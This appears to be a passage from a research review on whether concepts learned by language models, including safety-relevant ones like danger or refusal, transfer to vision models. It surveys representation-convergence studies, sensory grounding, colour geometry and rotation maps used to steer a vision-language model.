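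The method also worked in practice. A text model with 109 million parameters, trained on pairs of texts about the same image, scored 0.184 against DINOv2 on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, while Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.154. Scale is evidently not the only way to raise the score, and it may not be the most efficient. However, the theorem assumes that each observation identifies the scene completely, which captions rarely do. The score also comes from the small collection, so it doesn't show that the finer structure matches.

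### Several captions for one photograph

The original test gave each image one caption, but several captions can fit the same image and several images can fit the same caption. Koepke and colleagues tested how this affects the score, using a dataset with 12 generated images for each caption. As they added these images, the score with k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012. When they instead added captions to each image, it fell from 0.110 to 0.008.

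This looks like the fall in larger collections but has a different cause. With 12 koala pictures made from one caption, each picture's closest neighbours are mostly the other 11. The caption counts only once, so its neighbours have to be captions of something else. The two lists of neighbours then differ even if both models arrange everything in the same way. CKA, which compares the whole arrangement, stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 as the images were added. Koepke and colleagues therefore treat this result as a flaw in the neighbour score, and it shouldn't count as evidence against shared concepts.

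Having several captions can even help. He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, measured similarity differently, by how well a linear formula could predict one model's vectors from the other's. Averaging the vectors of several captions for the same image improved the predictions, up to about ten captions, but averaging mismatched captions did not. Averaging probably cancels out incidental differences in wording and leaves more of what the captions have in common.

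He and colleagues also altered the images. Turning them grey or rotating them by 15 degrees did not noticeably weaken the match, but removing the foreground objects did. Captions were harder to predict from the images when their words were scrambled. The match therefore depends on what the image shows and what the caption says, at least for everyday scenes.

### Whether better language models are more similar to vision models

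If the hypothesis is right, similarity should keep rising as language models improve. To test this, Koepke and colleagues fitted a line relating similarity to ability in 19 older models from the original study, then checked whether it predicted the similarity scores of 36 newer ones. It had some success when they measured ability by text prediction or common-sense completion, but failed when they used tests of science, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic. In those cases, guessing the newer models' average similarity score for each of them would have been more accurate than using the line, and similarity had levelled off among the strongest models.

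Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, replied in November that the captions partly explained the result. Wikipedia captions often contain very little information. In the pool from which Koepke and colleagues drew their million pairs, "coat of arms" was the entire caption 2,716 times. Herbst and colleagues used DOCCI, a set of photographs with long, careful descriptions written by people, and compared 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They measured the language models' ability with MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects. The correlation between a model's ability and its similarity to DINOv3 was 0.66 on DOCCI, 0.46 on the Wikipedia pairs and 0.26 on a third dataset with short, machine-written captions.

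Length alone does not explain the difference. When Herbst and colleagues had a language model cut the DOCCI captions to about a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59. They think it depends on captions being clean and describing what is visible. On DOCCI, they also found that the similarity had a correlation of 0.73 with scores on science questions, but no significant correlation with scores on arithmetic problems. This makes sense if the similarity reflects knowledge about the world, since arithmetic has little to do with what things look like.

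The two studies conflict less than they appear to because they tested different things. Koepke and colleagues tested whether new, strong models continue the trend among older ones, while Herbst and colleagues tested whether ability and similarity are correlated across both weak and strong models. Both results could occur if similarity rises with ability and then levels off. A correlation of 0.66 also means that ability accounts for less than half of the variation in similarity. The link exists, but it doesn't justify predicting that the next generation of language models will match vision models closely.

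### What counts as a high score

Huh and colleagues had left open how good a score like 0.16 is. Herbst and colleagues also took up this question, comparing the score with those of other pairs of models. On DOCCI and on COCO, a standard set of captioned everyday photographs, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3. Two models of the same modality scored around 0.5.

They also tested models trained to match images with text. CLIP, from OpenAI, learned to give an image and its caption similar vectors, and it scored 0.32 on COCO and 0.29 on DOCCI. The best separately trained pairs scored higher than CLIP. Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a newer model of the same kind as CLIP, scored 0.41 and 0.45. CLIP has been very useful in practice, so images and text can have enough in common to work with even at a score of about 0.3. All these scores are based on ten neighbours among 1,024 items.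 They show that the coarse match is stronger than the Wikipedia captions suggested, but they don't explain why scores fall in larger collections.

The shared part takes up only a small portion of the models' vectors. Herbst and colleagues compressed the vectors to fewer and fewer dimensions, keeping those along which the items varied most. About 100 dimensions preserved most of the similarity, although the language models' vectors had between 1,536 and 5,120. With very few dimensions, the similarity collapsed. Koepke and colleagues found their highest correlation with three directions. The two results are compatible because a few directions are enough to put all items in a rough order, but more are needed to identify the ten items closest to a given one.

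Most of what a language model represents about a caption may therefore have no clear counterpart in the vision model. A concept could lie inside or outside the shared 100 dimensions, and a neighbour score for captioned photographs doesn't show which is true of the refusal direction.

The 0.5 used as the standard of comparison is also open to some doubt. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models with each other on 800 reasoning problems, then did the same with untrained versions whose weights were random. The untrained networks were more alike, with an average CKA score of 0.864, against 0.612 for the trained ones, and a neighbour overlap of 0.592, against 0.435. Much of the similarity between language models must come from their common design and from being given the same text, and training made them less alike overall.

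This control compares only language models, and its result may not carry over to pairs of vision and language models. Two random networks that receive the same sentences both tend to give similar vectors to sentences with many words in common. A photograph and its caption share no words or other raw input, so similarity between them is harder to get without learning. If anything, the control makes the match between images and text look better, because part of the higher score between models of the same modality may have nothing to do with learned concepts.

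### Video and sound

There is less evidence for other modalities. *Dynamic Reflections* (2025), the first broad comparison of video and text models, found that the best video encoders match text about as well as the best image encoders do. The result depended heavily on how much information the frames and captions contained, and the models did poorly on examples chosen to be easily confused. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern for video as for images. After their correction, the neighbour score still rose with the language model's ability, provided the video encoder was large enough, but the CKA score did not.

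Koepke and colleagues repeated their test with 100,000 captioned videos and 100,000 captioned sound recordings. Again, the score fell as the collection grew if k was fixed, but stayed level if k grew with it. Better language models matched video slightly more closely, but there was no trend for sound. Koepke and colleagues suspect this is because the captions for sound recordings are very short. On speech, the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) cites work in which representations of speech and text became similar in the deeper layers, while the early layers stayed specific to each. Speech is easier to match with text than other sounds are, since a transcript contains most of what was said. For robots, Huh and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had not yet seen comparable convergence, partly because the field had no standard way to represent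 the state of the world.

### From scores to concepts

Nobody in this dispute denies that separately trained vision and language models group many of the same things together. The match remains after the correction for chance, and for broad categories it also holds in a collection of 15 million items. A concept such as "bird" or "vehicle" is therefore already partly aligned when developers join an encoder to a language model. The disagreement is about how much further the match goes, though part of it, such as the argument over multiple captions, concerns how a score behaves rather than concepts.

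Concepts that matter for safety often depend on finer distinctions. Two photographs might each show an adult handing a child a cup, with a carton of juice on the table in one and a bottle of bleach in the other. A text model would group a caption that mentions the bleach with dangers and emergencies. A vision model could reasonably place the two photographs close together because they are nearly identical. Koepke and colleagues' results give reason to expect such mismatches, though they used ordinary captioned images and did not test judgments of harm.

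Landau and Keren's point that how models use concepts matters, as well as how they arrange them, applies even between language models. Usama and Chang trained a probe on one model to predict whether its answer would be correct, then applied it to the other models. The probe was right 66% of the time, slightly better than the 63% expected from always guessing the more common outcome. But when they removed the directions the probe relied on, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers changed, so the models shared some information but made little use of it.

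## What text alone leaves out of a concept

If a text model's concept is missing something, the model adapted from it has to learn that part from images or do without it. The argument that learned values survive adaptation depends on the premise that text gave the model an adequate concept of harm. That concept is hard to test as a whole, but researchers have compared what models learn from text about thousands of ordinary words with what people report about those words.

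### Ratings of 4,442 words

Psychologists have collected large sets of ratings of what words mean to people. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated word meanings on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they are. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience a word's meaning through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with each of five parts of the body.

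Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four models the same questions and compared the answers for about 4,442 words. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also trained on images. Because ChatGPT replied that it had no body when asked about the senses, the researchers asked the models to rate how strongly humans experience each word. The ratings therefore reflect what a model can report about human experience.

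For each feature, they checked whether a model's ratings resembled one person's ratings as closely as another person's did. The table shows for how many features they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Kind of feature | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Sensory (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
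| Movement (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The text-only models did not reach the human level on any sensory or movement feature, even though the test somewhat favored them. A model that gives typical answers can agree with one person more closely than another person does, because each person's answers have quirks.

A model can fall short of people and still have learned something about a concept. GPT-3.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with average human ratings for pleasantness and 0.71 for concreteness. GPT-4's correlations were 0.93 for both, and even for touch and for actions with the hand or arm they were 0.76 and 0.66.

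Xu and colleagues also combined the features within each group (non-sensory, sensory and movement) and compared which words the models and people treated as similar. For the two OpenAI models, the match with people was only about 0.02 lower for sensory features than for non-sensory ones, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For the two Google models, the match was more than 0.2 lower for both sensory and movement features. Only the movement gap was therefore large in all four models. Perhaps people seldom write down how they move, or concepts of movement depend more on having a body.

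### Having the information and using it

Those models date from 2023, and newer ones match human ratings more closely. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, touch, self-motion, emotion and morality. The best model's average correlation with human ratings was 0.76, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.89 for people. Larger models generally did better.

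The result was very different when the models had to choose what to mention. Chlapanis and colleagues gave models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or associations for each. They sorted the answers into four categories (the senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social matters, and word associations) and compared how often models and people used each category for each word. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while the ceiling for people was about 0.97. In a second experiment with different words, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91. The models produced too many word associations and too few emotions and inner states, and larger models were not reliably better.

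A model can therefore describe the emotional side of a concept well when asked and still leave it out when nobody asks. For a concept like cruelty, that could matter more than a small error in a rating. Training on images hasn't removed the gap, since the models tested included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, all of which accept images.

### Whether training on images helps

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 in the ratings study, and Xu and colleagues examined whether images were the reason. If so, the improvement should be largest for features that people associate with sight, such as how easy something is to imagine, and it was. The strength of a feature's link to sight accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and for 26% between PaLM and Gemini. The models also improved on touch, perhaps because people can also see much of what they feel.

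But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images, and other evidence points to better training on text. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT models how similar pairs of colours, sounds and tastes are. GPT-4's correlation with people exceeded the older models' average by 0.15 for colours and by 0.16 for both musical pitch and taste. Training on images does little to explain the gains for pitch and taste. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performs about as well as GPT-4. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found GPT-4's ratings more human-like than those of GPT-4o, a later model that OpenAI trained on sound as well as images.

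Brain scans offer a comparison that doesn't depend on the text a model produces. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2026) used scans of 16 people thinking about 180 words, each presented in sentences and with pictures. The study measured how closely the arrangement of the words in people's brain activity correlated with their arrangement in ten models' activations.

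With pictures, every vision-language model matched the brain better than its text-only counterpart, but this is weak evidence about concepts because the text-only models did not receive the pictures. With sentences, all correlations were 0.10 or less. Two older models, VisualBERT and LXMERT, still did better than the text model BERT. The two adapted models, IDEFICS2 and LLaVA-NeXT, did not do significantly better than the language models they were built on, Mistral and Llama 3.

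Bavaresco and colleagues then gave the models the words without the pictures, and again compared the models with the scans of people who had seen the pictures. IDEFICS2 matched the brain better than Mistral did, which suggests that training on images had changed its concepts. But LLaVA-NeXT matched activity in the brain's visual network worse than Llama 3 did. An earlier study by two members of the team, using scans of people viewing single nouns, found that text-only models matched the brain better than models also trained on images. Training on images can apparently make a model's concepts more like ours, but it doesn't do so reliably.

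### Attributes of objects

A model's activations may contain information that its ratings leave out. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) trained probes to read 278 attributes, such as "is dangerous" or "made of wood", from models' activations for 1,854 kinds of object. Language models received the objects' names, mostly in sentences, and vision models received photographs. The probes were tested on objects left out of their training. The score combines the share of objects with the attribute that a probe found and the share of its picks that were correct, minus the score expected from guessing.

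Averaged over all attributes, the best language model, Gemma, scored 49.8 and the best model trained on images alone, Swin-V2, scored 47.0. SigLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with text, scored 50.1, and an untrained version of it scored 15.4. The trained models' averages are close, but their scores on individual attributes can differ more, as these examples show.

| Attribute | Swin-V2 (images) | Gemma (text) | CLIP's image encoder (images matched with text) |
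|---|---|---|---|
| has four legs | 78.5 | 75.7 | 76.6 |
| made of wood | 46.1 | 49.7 | 47.8 |
| tastes sweet | 72.9 | 71.8 | 72.9 |
| is dangerous | 38.7 | 51.0 | 44.8 |

The gap is largest for danger, where the text model is ahead. This makes sense because people often write about the harm an object can do, even when it doesn't look dangerous. Danger is only one attribute, but the result suggests that a vision-language model may depend more on its language backbone to recognise danger than to count legs.

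When a probe finds sweetness in a model trained only on photographs, it may be detecting food in general, as Oneata and colleagues point out. The models did better on attributes that belong mostly to one category of object, which fits this explanation. It would also explain why taste attributes were among the easiest to probe, although taste was the feature on which GPT-3.5 and PaLM fell furthest behind people in the ratings study. The vision models also misclassified a tablecloth as having four legs, presumably because photographs of tablecloths usually include a table.

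Another limitation is that GPT-4o decided which attributes apply to which objects, although it agreed with at least 94% of the human-written attributes in a sample. In a second test, where the probes predicted human ratings of 155 objects, the text models Gemma and DeBERTa did best. Attributes related to sound were the hardest for every type of model.

### Visual abilities learned from text

A text model may also acquire skills that become useful once it receives images. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained more than a hundred language models, most with three billion parameters, on different mixtures of text. They then attached an image encoder to each model and trained it on questions about pictures.

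Text about code, mathematics and science helped most with visual reasoning, such as counting objects and solving picture puzzles. Performance kept improving until such text made up about 75% of the mixture. The benefit appeared with three encoders, so it probably came from the language model. Text describing what things look like was also necessary, but a small amount was enough. The best mixture contained about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description.

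These effects are real but modest. Across the mixtures in Han and colleagues' main search, the average score on visual questions ranged only from 30.7 to 32.7. Raising the share of code from none to all of the text made the explanations six times as long, but another model judged only 9.5% of them sound, up from 4.5%.

Perception depended more on the encoder and on training with images. When the perception questions were removed from that training, performance fell most on reading text and charts and on answering general questions about pictures. Among the text sources, a broad sample of the web gave the best perception, especially of smaller objects, while no specialised source helped consistently. Han and colleagues did not identify an ability that comes only from images. But a model cannot learn from text whether a particular photograph contains a fork, so at least that information has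 to come through the encoder.

They also did not test whether harmful associations learned from text, such as linking a job with one gender, affect how a model interprets pictures, although a text model can pass on these associations along with its skills.

### Colour

Colour is a clear example of what text provides. A model can learn that orange lies between red and yellow from phrases such as "reddish orange" and "yellowish orange", without any images of them. To check how much of this structure models learn, researchers use CIELAB, a system that gives each colour three coordinates: L for lightness, a for its position between green and red, and b for its position between blue and yellow. Colours that are close together in CIELAB look similar to people.

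Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared the vectors for 18 colour words in three text models with the positions of those colours in CIELAB. They converted the distance d between two colours into a similarity:

similarity = exp(−0.001 · d²)

A distance of 10 gives 0.90 and a distance of 50 gives 0.08. Beyond that the value is close to zero, because two very different colours don't look much more different as the distance between them grows.

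The text models reproduced the broad pattern of color similarity. In BERT, as in CIELAB, the words closest to "violet" included "purple", "lavender" and "pink", and the furthest included "olive" and "black". But the order within such groups did not consistently match. The rank correlation with CIELAB similarities was 0.26 in BERT's best layer, and even simple counts of which words occur near each other reached 0.17.

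The same is largely true of larger models. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compared how models arrange thousands of colour descriptions with CIELAB, a colour space based on human perception, using a similarity measure called CKA, on which 1 is a perfect match. Descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", scored between 0.31 and 0.41 at best, while others, such as "dull teal", scored 0.10 or less. Despite this poor overall match, a probe could tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy in one model.

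The match was strongest in the first few layers, and in several models it peaked before any layer had processed the words. It then fell steeply towards the output. This could be a problem for transfer, because Nikankin and colleagues found that representations of images come to resemble those of matching text only in later layers. By then, the concepts learned from text may have lost much of their colour structure, though nobody has shown this within a single model.

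Models can look much better when they answer questions. In the study by Marjieh and colleagues, GPT-4's judgments of colour similarity correlated at 0.89 with people's and reproduced the familiar colour wheel. But the researchers identified the colours by hex codes, such as #FF0000 for red, which specify the amounts of red, green and blue light, so GPT-4 could have worked out part of the answer from the codes. Training on images may help with the finer structure. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) cites work by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi that compared sixteen networks and found that CLIP came closest to the details of human colour judgments.

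### Whether relations among words are enough

Some would object that text leaves out nothing essential, because a word's meaning consists in its relations to other words. Marjieh and colleagues ask us to imagine an expedition to a planet whose inhabitants have gone, leaving only a huge archive of text. If we could work out from the archive which colours the inhabitants found similar, which they found warm and which they associated with danger, it is not obvious what else there would be to know. People born blind can acquire a rich understanding of colour through language, which lends the objection some support.

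Xu and colleagues note that a blind person differs from a text model. Someone who cannot see a flower can still touch and smell it, and can connect what others say about it to those experiences. Theories of grounded cognition go further and treat sensory and emotional experience as part of the concept itself. On that view, learning every relation among words would still leave a concept incomplete.

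Distances between colours alone also can't determine which word belongs to which colour, and this problem doesn't depend on any theory of experience. Reversing the sign of the a coordinate for every colour in CIELAB exchanges the red and green sides but leaves every distance the same, as in the earlier mirror-image example with the refusal direction. Reading that blood is red and grass is green doesn't help, because "blood" and "grass" are also just words until something connects them to the world.

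A defender of the objection can reply that real colours are less symmetrical than this. Vivid yellow is much lighter than vivid blue, for example, and languages divide some regions of colour more finely than others. With enough such irregularities, only one way of matching words to colours might fit. But finding that match requires colours to compare the words with, and a text model has none. Loyola and colleagues add that agreement between models isn't evidence of a link to perception. They found that models arrange colours similarly in different languages, but attribute the similarity to how people use colour words.

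The dispute about meaning matters less for an adapted model than it first appears. The model's projector trains on images paired with text, which can connect "red" to red things, a link that relations between words leave open. If those relations are already rich, a few such connections may supply much of what is missing. Photographs are less likely to make up for what text leaves out about movement or pain, because a picture of someone lifting a hot pan doesn't convey how heavy the pan feels or how much it burns.

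## Whether a simple map carries text concepts into vision

If a vision model arranges colours as a text model arranges colour words, a projector may need only a few matched pairs, such as red images with the word "red", to learn how one arrangement fits onto the other. It could then match the remaining colours without examples. Researchers test this by fitting a simple map between two models on some concepts, then trying it on concepts they left out.

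### Linear maps and rotations

Let x be a concept's vector in one model and y its vector in another. A linear map multiplies x by a table of numbers W, which can turn, stretch and skew the whole space. A rotation R can only turn it or, as researchers use the term, mirror it, so all lengths and angles stay the same. Researchers fit either kind by making the total error over the known pairs as small as possible:

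linear map: choose W to minimise Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

rotation: choose R to minimise Σᵢ ‖Rxᵢ − yᵢ‖², where RᵀR = I

Suppose a text model has "dog" at (2, 0) and "car" at (0, 1), and a vision model has dogs at (0, 2) and cars at (−1, 0). A quarter turn maps both words to their positions in the vision model. It also predicts that if "elephant" is at (2, 1) in the text model, elephants should be at (−1, 2) in the vision model. If dogs were at (0, 6) instead, no rotation would fit, but a linear map could fit perfectly by turning and stretching one axis threefold.

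With vectors of 1,024 numbers, a linear map can fit almost any 1,024 pairs exactly, even if the pairs are matched at random. A rotation can do so only if the two sets of vectors already have the same lengths and the same angles between them, so it is the stricter test of whether two models share an arrangement. The known pairs also determine details that the arrangement alone doesn't, such as which side of the colour space is red and which is green.

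A stricter map can also work better. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares maps between language models each trained on a single language. More flexible maps came closer to the target vectors on average, but the rotation, which is stricter, found the right match more often. Its accuracy was 88.7%, compared with 0.2% without any map.

### Early maps between pictures and words

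In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), Merullo and colleagues trained one linear layer to convert the output of a frozen image encoder into input for GPT-J, a frozen language model. They compared three encoders: CLIP, which had learned from captions; NF-ResNet, from class labels; and BEIT, from images alone. The more an encoder's training had drawn on language, the better the system identified the kind of animal in a photograph. With BEIT, the layer mostly conveyed coarse properties of the animal rather than its exact kind.

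The training captions could mention the same animals, so this didn't test unseen concepts. The layer also learned from the finished captions, so it could learn to produce any input that made GPT-J write the right words. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that such success can mean little. They successfully connected networks trained on different tasks and modalities, and even clusters of random noise, to trained image classifiers.

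Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, fitted rotations directly from vision models' representations to those of language models. For each concept, they averaged a vision model's vectors over many photographs and a language model's vectors for the word over many Wikipedia sentences. They fitted the rotation on 70% of the concepts. For each remaining concept, they rotated the image vector into the language model's space and found the nearest of 79,059 candidate words.

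With the best pair of models, the right word was among the nearest 100 for 64% of concepts, among the nearest ten for about a third, and the single nearest for about one in twenty. The control maps, including one fitted on shuffled words, placed the right word among the nearest 100 for fewer than 1% of concepts. A hundred words is about the size of a broad category. Photographs of carabiners, for example, landed nearest to "clamp", "wrench" and "screwdriver".

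Some concepts were much easier to match than others. For the same pair of models, the share with the right word in the nearest 100 was:

| Property of the concept | Easier cases | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Meanings of the word | 57% (one) | 25% (four or more) |
| Frequency of the word | 64% (rare) | 25% (among the 10,000 most common) |
| Variety in how texts use the word | 68% (low) | 44% (high) |
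| Variety among the photographs | 71% (low) | 58% (high) |

Words such as "attack" and "danger" are common, have several senses and have no typical picture, so they fall on the harder side of every row. Rotations fitted only on nouns also carried over coarsely to verbs. Out of 1,690 candidates, the right verb was usually among the nearest 100 but was the nearest at most 1% of the time.

Li and colleagues also tried to match the two arrangements without any known pairs, and every method failed. This failure bears on the argument that the irregularities of colour might be enough to tell which word belongs to which colour. But the methods could recover a good match when they started close to one, so the arrangements may contain enough information for a match that is hard to find.

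Ruthardt, Burghouts and colleagues (2024), in *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment*, tested unseen classes with a more flexible map. They trained a linear layer to map descriptions from a frozen language model into DINOv2's space, using some classes of animals, birds, aircraft and everyday objects, then had the system sort photographs into other classes from the same four collections. The best language model reached an average accuracy of 45.0%. Accuracy was only 4.5% when they replaced the descriptions with meaningless codes, so most of the success must have come from the text model's knowledge of how the classes relate.

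### Finding a direction for each word

These studies compare the vectors that models compute for inputs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Ross Murphy and Gabriel Brostow, University College London, November 2026) instead compares how directions affect a model's output. It uses the Jacobian lens, a method that Gurnee and colleagues introduced earlier that year.

The method starts from the end of the model, which scores each word w by comparing its last activation with a stored vector u_w. Murphy and Brostow then go back to an earlier layer and calculate how a slight change to each number there would change each number at the end. They do this for 256 short passages and average the results into one table, J. Combining the two gives

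v_w = Jᵀu_w

This is the direction at the earlier layer in which a small change most increases the model's tendency to say the word, either immediately or later in the text. Any vision-language model also has such directions for images, because changing the vector for an image patch affects the answer. Researchers can trace that effect through the projector and the language backbone.

Murphy and Brostow did this for the smallest Qwen3-VL, which has two billion parameters. They chose the end of its vision encoder, where a photograph is still 576 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers each. They fitted a rotation from the word directions of a text-only model, Llama-3.1-8B, to those of Qwen3-VL, using 1,446 words that excluded the names of all the objects they would test. Llama's vectors have more dimensions than Qwen3-VL's, so the map also discards the part that has no counterpart in Qwen3-VL.

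### From a dog to an elephant

To change a dog into an elephant, they subtracted Llama's direction for "dog" from its direction for "elephant" and applied the rotation R:

δ = R(v_elephant − v_dog)

They scaled δ to 8% of a typical patch vector's length and added it to every patch vector of a photograph of a dog. When asked what was in the picture, Qwen3-VL answered "elephant".

The full test used 24 such swaps among 12 kinds of object, with 30 photographs for each swap. Murphy and Brostow repeated it with directions from three other language models. Qwen3-VL named the new object in 87% of cases overall, and in 91% for the three source models trained only on text. Qwen3-VL's own directions, which need no map, succeeded in 99% of cases. The best linear map reached 84% at its best strength. When both maps used that weaker push, it outperformed the rotation by 85% to 72%, so which map does better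 depends on the strength.

The effect was also limited to the part of the image they changed. They placed two photographs of the old object side by side and changed the patches of only one. Qwen3-VL named the new object for that half alone in 92% of cases, about as often as when that half actually showed the new object (90%). Without the added direction, it did so in 0.05% of cases, and a rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs never produced this result.

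A cruder explanation is that δ makes the model say "elephant" whatever the picture shows. Murphy and Brostow tested this by applying the same directions to unrelated, grey and blank images, where they produced the new object's name in only 26–38% of cases. The effect therefore depends partly on what is in the picture, although about a third is still a substantial rate. They also asked questions that didn't name the object, such as whether it was alive or had wheels. Where the right answer differed between the old object and the new one, the model gave the answer for the new one 74% of the time. Writing the new object's name in the prompt produced that answer only 17–21% of the time. This is the best evidence that δ changes how the model processes the picture as well as which word it says.

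Another control used GloVe vectors, an older kind of word vector computed from how often words occur near each other. After a rotation of their own, they succeeded in 51% of cases, so simple text statistics can produce more than half of the effect without a large language model.

### Image classifiers trained without text

Qwen3-VL is a weak test of whether vision and language models agree independently, because it trained on paired images and text. Murphy and Brostow also found its visual directions by tracing back from word scores through its language backbone. The match with Llama may therefore be largely a match between two language models. Language models are known to be similar to one another, and Murphy and Brostow found that a rotation between language models of different families preserves most of a direction's side effects on other words.

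Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that had never received text. Each classifier sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which are identified only by number. Its final scores give a direction for each class, as word scores do. They fitted rotations on nearly 600 class names, leaving out 120 test classes and those closest to them in meaning, and paired every classifier with each of 23 language models.

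In all 437 pairs, a language model's direction for a word, once rotated, made the matching class more likely in the classifier, and a classifier's rotated direction made the matching word more likely in the language model. On average, a word's direction multiplied the odds of its class relative to the other classes by about 20.

The classifier's own direction multiplied them by far more, about 700,000. On the logarithmic scale that Murphy and Brostow use, the rotation achieved 23% of the full effect, and 20% in the other direction. About two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes, as if a push towards one breed of dog had mostly promoted dogs in general. In 47% of tests, the part of the increase specific to the target was larger than that for any of its relatives, compared with 29% expected by chance.

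So the agreement doesn't require training on paired images and text, but without that training it is partial and mostly concerns broad categories. Even these classifiers depend partly on language. The ImageNet classes come from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, so people had already decided which photographs belong under one name.

The agreement also disappears for some vision models. Murphy and Brostow added a simple classifier to DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned from images alone. The classifier's directions resembled those of language models less than the directions they got after replacing the encoder's layers with random ones. In CLIP, the agreement came from the part that processes text. The agreement appears to require a network trained end to end to produce words or categories.

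Murphy and Brostow partly explain why a rotation does nearly as well as a linear map. In the two-layer network that Braun and colleagues studied, stretching the activations could leave the output unchanged, so the angles between them meant little. Most current models rescale each activation vector to a standard length before using it. Murphy and Brostow prove that, with this rescaling, only a rotation with uniform scaling can leave the rest of the network unaffected. This makes angles meaningful within one model but doesn't explain why two models should have the same angles. Murphy and Brostow suggest, but don't test, that both models have learned the same relations from the same world.

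### Whether the model normally uses the direction

Steering a model along a direction can't show that the model relies on that direction when nobody intervenes. The direction may mix several concepts, other directions may steer the model equally well, and the intervention may work through a route that ordinary inputs don't take (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*).

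The point is fairly strong here because the Jacobian lens selects directions for their effect on the output. A real photograph of an elephant might make Qwen3-VL answer "elephant" by changing the activations in quite different directions. Researchers could test this more directly with ablation, by removing the rotated "elephant" direction from the model's activations on photographs of elephants and checking whether it stopped recognising them. The half-image and attribute results make it more plausible that the model uses something close to these directions, but those experiments also worked by adding a vector.

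In the earlier example of an adult handing a child a cup, a rotated "bleach minus juice" direction might well change how the model describes the carton on the table. Safety depends on whether an actual bottle of bleach changes the activations in the same way, and whether the model then warns anyone.

The choice of concepts also limits the inference. The main test used 12 kinds of everyday object, each with a single-token name. A wider range of objects was tested in SDXL, an image generator that uses CLIP's text encoders to process prompts. Directions rotated into those encoders made SDXL draw the new object in 55% of images for 40 kinds of object, but in only 26% for 229 others. The success rate for the best linear map also fell, from 66% to 32%, so most of the drop isn't specific to rotations.

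The closest test of whether values transfer used only text. Murphy and Brostow mapped directions for seven character traits from some chat models to others, using rotations fitted on ordinary words. On average, the rotated directions had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions. A map fitted on words can therefore carry at least some behavioural tendencies between language models. Separate experiments are needed to test whether directions for refusal work across modalities.

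### Broad categories and fine detail

Murphy and Brostow's 87% success rate is far from the low neighbour scores that Koepke and colleagues found in large collections, mostly because the two tests measure different things. The neighbour score depends on individual photographs and captions, whereas Murphy and Brostow used one direction for a whole class of object and counted a success when the model output "elephant" instead of "dog". Two models can pass the second test even if they differ in which of a thousand elephant photographs they represent as most alike.

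When studies of maps measure finer distinctions, they find the same weakness. Li and colleagues' rotation found the right region of the vocabulary far more often than the right word, and the text-free classifiers responded mostly to broad categories. *On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations* (Sarkar, 2026) fitted rotations between DINOv2 and a small text encoder and tried to match 1,000 photographs with their captions. Rotations fitted on 20, 100 and 500 known pairs matched 2.1%, 12.1% and 55.5% of the photographs correctly. These figures are suspiciously close to the 2%, 10% and 50% of photographs used for fitting. If the results include the fitted pairs, as the description suggests, the rotations did much worse on new photographs than the figures imply.

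Koepke and colleagues argue that earlier successes with simple maps came from restricted settings, such as collections with 100 classes, and don't hold for realistic data. This objection counts against treating a rotation as proof that the models have converged on one representation, but less against the narrower claim that a map can carry the concept of an elephant from text into vision.

The tests also differ in which vectors they compare. Murphy and Brostow found a correlation of 0.07, within the range of chance, between the language models' arrangement of words and Qwen3-VL's arrangement of average patch activations for the same words. The correlation was 0.33 when they used the directions that affect the answer instead of activations. Rotations fitted on those directions also changed the answer about twice as often as rotations fitted on activations. Cluttered photographs caused part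 of the gap, which narrowed with pictures of single objects. In the text-free classifiers, activations did at least as well as the directions. A usable match can therefore exist even when activations show little similarity, but this does not apply to every kind of model.

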